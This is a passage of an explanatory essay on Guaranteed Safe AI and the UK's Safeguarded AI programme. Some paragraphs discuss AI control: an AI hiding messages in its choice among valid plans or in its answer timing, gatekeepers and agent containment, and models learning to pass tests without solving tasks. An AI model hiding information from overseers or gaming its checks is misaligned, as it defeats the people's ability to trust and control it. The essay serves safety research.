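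Her essay contains part of an answer, which is to limit how much the AI can communicate. If 1,023 plans meet the specification, the AI can choose one of them or decline to answer. Those 1,024 options let it convey 10 bits of information, which could carry a hidden message. If the verifier also proves that only one plan qualifies, the AI can only give that plan or decline, which conveys one bit. Another commenter went further and suggested assuming that people can safely receive some number of bits and limiting use of the AI accordingly. This commenter acknowledged that nobody knows the right number, and the AI might leak more information through the time it takes to answer. The method also excludes most work that people want from an AI, such as writing or design, where many answers are acceptable.

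Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that GS AI is feasible, but about powerful general AI when arguing that it matters. Ammann's best response is that verified power grids, water systems and software would leave a hostile AI with fewer ways to do damage. That is a good reason to build them, but they would protect people from a powerful AI without guaranteeing anything about the AI itself.

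### What the word "guarantee" promises

Dickson accuses advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. This fits some passages by Tegmark and Omohundro, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for a quantitative bound. Ammann calls the choice between certainty and mere estimates a false dichotomy, because proven bounds and asymptotic guarantees lie between the two.

In the discussion of his essay, Dickson replied that only near-certainty is worth having against an adversary. A short calculation partly supports him. If each order for dangerous DNA has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing a screening system, someone who places 100 such orders has a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, of getting at least one through. If the chance per order is one in a million, the probability is about 0.01 per cent. The bound on that chance therefore has to be very small, but it doesn't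 have to be zero. It also has to hold for the worst possible order, not just on average, because an attacker who finds one sequence that always passes can keep using it.

Hatfield-Dodds likes the proposal to monitor systems while they run, but he said that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. Monitoring is compatible with a guarantee, because the monitor checks the condition the guarantee depends on. But readers who see "guaranteed" in the name may not realise that there is a condition.

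Some supporters have come to a similar view. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), the writer of the GS AI newsletter argues that a proof can close the gap between a program and its specification, but not the gap between the specification and the world. An attacker can also use side channels that the specification may ignore, such as the time a program takes to run. The writer therefore presents formal verification as one layer of defence among several, criticises earlier position papers for suggesting otherwise, and has rebranded the newsletter accordingly.

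### Will AI help soon enough?

Dickson expected AI to become good at finding proofs, but he doubted that it would help much with modelling and specification until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann expected modelling assistants to arrive soon and work much like coding assistants. They would suggest parts of a model and look for counterexamples, while human experts checked the result.

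AI has become much better at proving theorems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that this proof came with a Lean certificate, although hardly anyone understood any of the new proofs yet. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. That proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

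A program can check 17.4 million lines, which no person could do by hand. Aaronson describes a similar experience in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026). He believed an AI's proof of a conjecture named after him before he understood the proof, because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it.

The gains extend to software. Ammann, who now directs the British programme Safeguarded AI, reports in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years. Ammann also cites a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, in which off-the-shelf AI models wrote verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. A team at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression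 library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

In these cases, people could state exactly what the AI had to prove. Even so, the zlib theorem doesn't require the program to compress anything, so a program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. That omission is easy to spot in a one-line requirement, but a similar one in a specification for a power grid would be much harder to notice, and a faster theorem prover would not reveal it.

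AI tools can help with some specifications. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a prototype that spares users from writing formal logic. The prototype automatically attaches conditions to each dangerous operation in a program, and a language model must prove that the program meets them. In a case study, the resulting code provably avoided one common flaw in how programs handle file paths. This worked because security experts had already identified the flaw.

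The evidence is much thinner for world models. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Florent Delgrange proposes that a language model should write the world model as a program, which a verifier would check and the AI would revise after new observations. He describes a warehouse delivery robot whose model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, because the robot has never encountered forklifts there. The robot could crash despite a valid proof based on that model, so Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified. He also notes that some current methods for verifying an agent as it learns need an accurate model of the dangers in advance, some need fully known dynamics, and others do not scale to large environments.

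Dickson was therefore too pessimistic about software, where verification already takes far less work because of AI. His doubts about physical systems still stand. Ammann herself writes in her 2026 letter that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

### Does every safe system have a proof?

Omohundro made a stronger claim for formal methods. Replying to Dickson, he argued that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property a system has must have a formal proof.

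The theorem is weaker than that. It applies to first-order logic, the standard logic for statements about "all" or "some" objects, and shows that any statement true in every possible situation that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A real system is only one such situation. Suppose the axioms describe the hospital robot's speed, brakes and sensors, and that in fact nobody ever enters the corridor at night. Then the robot never hits anyone at night. But this cannot be proved from the axioms, because they also allow a situation in which someone arrives at midnight and the robot hits her. Adding "nobody enters at night" as an axiom would make a proof possible, but only observation can support that axiom.

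Some truths about software cannot be proved, even though software follows exact rules. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and open a valve if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the valve never opens. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this cannot be proved from the axioms, because the proof would also show that they are consistent. Practical programs rarely raise such problems, and simple proof techniques are enough for much real code, as *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out.

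Omohundro's practical argument is better than his appeal to Gödel. Complex systems are rarely safe by accident, and engineers who have good reasons to think a system is safe can learn a lot by trying to write those reasons as a proof. Failing to do so gives them less reason for confidence but does not show that the system is dangerous.

### Reception and competition

The Singapore Consensus, which Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) drew up for a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its research priorities. This covers turning what an AI has learned into verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling systems from smaller verified parts. Listing this research as a priority does not show that it will succeed. The endorsement is also not fully independent, since Tegmark, Russell and Bengio sat on the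 eight-person planning committee.

Verified code might be limited to tasks that people can spell out. In the document's example, a physicist can usually write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not how she recognises her mother. Hatfield-Dodds expects that explicit software won't be able to compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He therefore expects people to keep using unverified systems for those tasks, which means someone will have to manage the risks.

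He also doubts that developers can keep AI safe by building only tools that answer questions. A user can ask such a tool what to do next, carry out the answer automatically and repeat, which turns the tool into an agent. Omohundro recognises this danger and wants infrastructure that blocks dangerous actions unless they come with a proof. He thinks this would be easier if powerful AI needed enormous data centres, which governments can regulate. But he worries that models small enough to run on a phone may also become dangerous. The gatekeepers would then have to protect every system that such a model could attack.

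## What has the UK's Safeguarded AI programme done with the idea?

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million British research programme that set out in 2024 to build guaranteed safe AI and show it working in fields such as energy and clinical trials. Its leaders also wanted international agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a gatekeeper, a verified component that lets through only outputs shown to meet a specification. They have since set that goal aside. The programme now builds tools for AI-assisted verification and pays teams to prove that important software is secure.

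The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state agency for high-risk research, funds the programme. Lewin (2025) reports in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* that ARIA was created by an Act of Parliament and modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. Each programme has a director who can redirect its funding as the research develops. Directors usually serve for three years and may stay for two more, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026).

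Several of Barrett's co-authors on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* have helped to run the programme. Dalrymple, the lead author, was its first director. Ammann, who coordinated the paper, worked under him and later succeeded him, and Bengio became scientific director. Barrett has no known role in the programme and leads none of the 22 theory projects on ARIA's list of June 2026. His clearest link to it is a footnote in its cybersecurity call that cites "Certificates in AI: Learn but Verify", an article he co-wrote, among works on how AI is changing formal verification.

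### The design of 2024

The original programme had three technical areas. The first would create a language for writing world models and specifications, and software for checking proof certificates. The second would develop the machine learning needed to produce those models and proofs. The third would apply the results to physical systems.

An early ARIA programme page quotes Dalrymple describing the plan to use general-purpose AI to build specialised systems that can carry guarantees. For example, an electricity company could have the AI write a controller to balance its network, along with a proof that the controller keeps the network stable in an agreed world model. The gatekeeper would check the proof before the controller could run. Dalrymple's team hoped working examples would show that this was a practical and much safer alternative to giving people direct access to a powerful model.

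Mathematicians and computer scientists worked on the theory first. ARIA asked them for a "dissertation-length definition" of languages that could describe world models, probabilistic specifications, neural network controllers and certificates. At least seven of the theory projects had closed by September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) announced that a further £14.2 million was available for software developers to turn the theory into working tools.

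ARIA funded nine teams to work on applications, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH lead one application project, SAILS, which deals with the supply of medicines. Their team interviewed more than 80 people working in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products, according to ARIA's programme page of December 2026. These are useful first steps towards a world model and a specification, but ARIA has not reported a deployed system with a quantitative guarantee.

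### Cancelling the machine-learning award

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work, and required it to have strong governance and security. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for those proposals, ARIA cancelled the award.

Dalrymple explains why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, showed the same trend. He now expected ordinary commercial models to soon gain many of the necessary skills, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. He told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably reject every proposal. The technology officer asked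 why they didn't stop the competition at once, the chief executive agreed, and the £18 million went to the tools instead.

For software, later events support Dalrymple's forecast. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The programme also needed machine learning to write sound world models of physical systems, and the evidence that AI can do this is much weaker.

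The decision also made the programme more dependent on commercial AI companies. This dependence matters little for proofs, because a small checker can reject a bad proof whoever wrote it. It matters more when an AI helps write a specification, because no checker can verify that the specification expresses what people want. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann treats it as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

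Dalrymple expects the companies to benefit as well. ARIA will release its tools as open source, and developers could use them to train models in formal reasoning. A proof checker suits this training better than ordinary software tests, because a model may learn to pass those tests without solving the problem. Dalrymple calls the arrangement a "win-win", but it means a safety programme would also help make frontier models more capable.

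### Dropping the second phase of physical applications

In early 2026 ARIA cancelled its planned second call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. The first-phase projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few.

In its explanation, ARIA said the earlier plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and concluded that progress had ruled this out. This weakens the case for a gatekeeper, which can control what an AI does only if users cannot get the same AI without one. A power company might still choose a verified controller, but an attacker would use the unrestricted model.

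In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to improve "societal resilience", which means making the systems people depend on harder to damage. Dalrymple had given another reason for moving towards software: researchers can get results and correct their mistakes faster there.

These are good reasons to start with cybersecurity, but the change removes the second phase's test of whether researchers can build world models of physical systems that are both sound and useful, which critics of GS AI doubt most. The first-phase projects may provide some evidence. Ammann wants to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and she is considering another call for applications in 2027. The programme is due to finish at the end of that year.

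The programme's director also changed. Dalrymple became technical adviser after almost three years in the role, and Ammann took over. ARIA's programme page still listed Ammann as director in mid-October 2026, but by December its team list included no director, so it is unclear who runs the programme now. Kathleen Fisher became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Its founding chair, Matt Clifford, resigned that September after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest over his new job at Anthropic, as Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports.

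### Tools for large numbers of AI agents

Existing proof tools are designed for people, who write proofs in text files and check them one after another. Ammann's thesis describes a shared database in which many AI agents could work at once, each on its own copy. The database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof. If two agents made incompatible changes, it would identify the requirement they had broken, whereas today's tools show only which lines of text differ.

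The database would also store neural certificates, which are trained functions that make a property easier to prove. Suppose a neural network gives every state of an electricity grid a score that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Suppose also that, from any state, the average score after the next step is no higher than the current score. If the grid starts with a score of 0.01, the chance that it ever becomes unsafe is at most 1 per cent. To see why, suppose we stop each run as soon as the grid becomes unsafe. If more than 1 per cent of runs ended that way, their scores alone would bring the average above 0.01, which is impossible because the average started at 0.01 and cannot rise.

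Training can find such a function even when nobody could write one by hand. The verifier then has to check that the function meets the conditions in every state. This is a neural network verification problem, and Barrett helped develop that field.

As AI takes over the search for proofs, mistakes are more likely to lie in the specifications and assumptions, so ARIA is also funding work on interfaces that bring hidden assumptions and unusual cases to a reviewer's attention. It wants ways for the people affected to help decide how much risk is acceptable, as the GS AI paper recommended. It also aims to let a regulator or buyer confirm that a certificate belongs to the system in front of them, which was one of Dickson's concerns.

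### Proving that software is secure

The main precedent for the cybersecurity work is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA programme that Fisher led before she joined ARIA. Between 2012 and 2017, its researchers built formally verified flight-control software, including software for a crewed helicopter. Ammann recounts in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that expert attackers could not break it. HACMS showed that verified software can survive attacks on real vehicles, but the methods were too slow and expensive to become standard in industry. CompCert, an earlier verified compiler, had taken six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

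ARIA wants to find out whether AI can reduce that cost enough to protect widely used software. In May 2026 it offered £20 million for three to six teams and a separate group of attackers. It has since backed eight projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. More teams can still apply.

Each team must produce software ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its most important security properties. The team must also state which attacks it considers, what it assumes and which parts of the system remain unproved. ARIA requires the teams to publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them.

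ARIA's call for proposals illustrates this with WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections between devices. The suggested project is a verified control plane, the software that decides which devices may connect to which others. The main requirement is that only authorised devices can find and reach a protected resource. To prove it, a team would show that the requirement holds at the start and that no operation can break it, whether adding a device, replacing a key, changing the policy or withdrawing access. The requirement then holds after any sequence of those operations.

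If an administrator blocks a stolen laptop while another device is offline, the offline device may still have an old list that allows the laptop. The specification has to cover this case, or an attacker could use the outdated list. The example also assumes that WireGuard's encryption works and that devices received their identities correctly, so the proof would not protect a network whose administrator had given an identity to an impostor.

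ARIA limits the work to attacks that consist of sending data to a system. It excludes attacks that rely on tricking employees, exploiting badly configured software, tampering with suppliers or measuring physical signals such as power use. ARIA estimates that the attacks the work covers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

A proof about source code may miss faults that a compiler introduces when it produces machine code, or faults in the processor. ARIA wants teams to extend their proofs to the machine code and the processor over time. This is difficult because the rules for a processor often exist only in long, ambiguous manuals, which someone must first turn into exact definitions.

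The projects run in eight-week sprints. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent group, which can see the team's work throughout, then spends one week attacking it. In the last week, the team studies the attackers' report and chooses its next target. The schedule, from September 2026 to November 2027, leaves room for seven or eight sprints.

If the proof checker is sound, a successful attack must exploit something the proofs cannot test: a gap in the specification, a false assumption or an unproved part of the system. The reports should show how often verified software fails for these reasons. A component that survives one week may still have such a weakness, although repeated attacks by people who know the code are a demanding test. ARIA's programme page listed no results from the eight projects as of December 2026.

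### How much of the original plan remains?

The programme still relies on machine-checked proofs, as the paper does. Its theory work still follows the paper's wider framework, covering uncertainty with and without probabilities, and specifications that limit the chance of harm compared with doing nothing.

The cybersecurity projects use less of that framework. Under the stated assumptions, a device either can or cannot reach a forbidden resource, so the proof need not involve probabilities. The world model consists mainly of the rules of the programming language or processor and a list of what an attacker can do. Success would show that AI can make verification practical for important software, but it would provide little evidence that anyone can write a sound model of a hospital or a population.

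The larger change is that ARIA no longer relies on governments and engineers agreeing to a gatekeeper. A general gatekeeper would have restricted the developers and users of powerful AI, so it would have needed wide agreement to work. A verified component protects whoever installs it, even if nobody else cooperates, but it does not limit the AI outside it. The work on containing AI agents comes closest to the original aim, since a verified barrier could restrict what an agent can reach, although it would not ensure that the agent uses its permitted access safely. Ammann still hopes that working examples will change what governments and engineers believe is possible.
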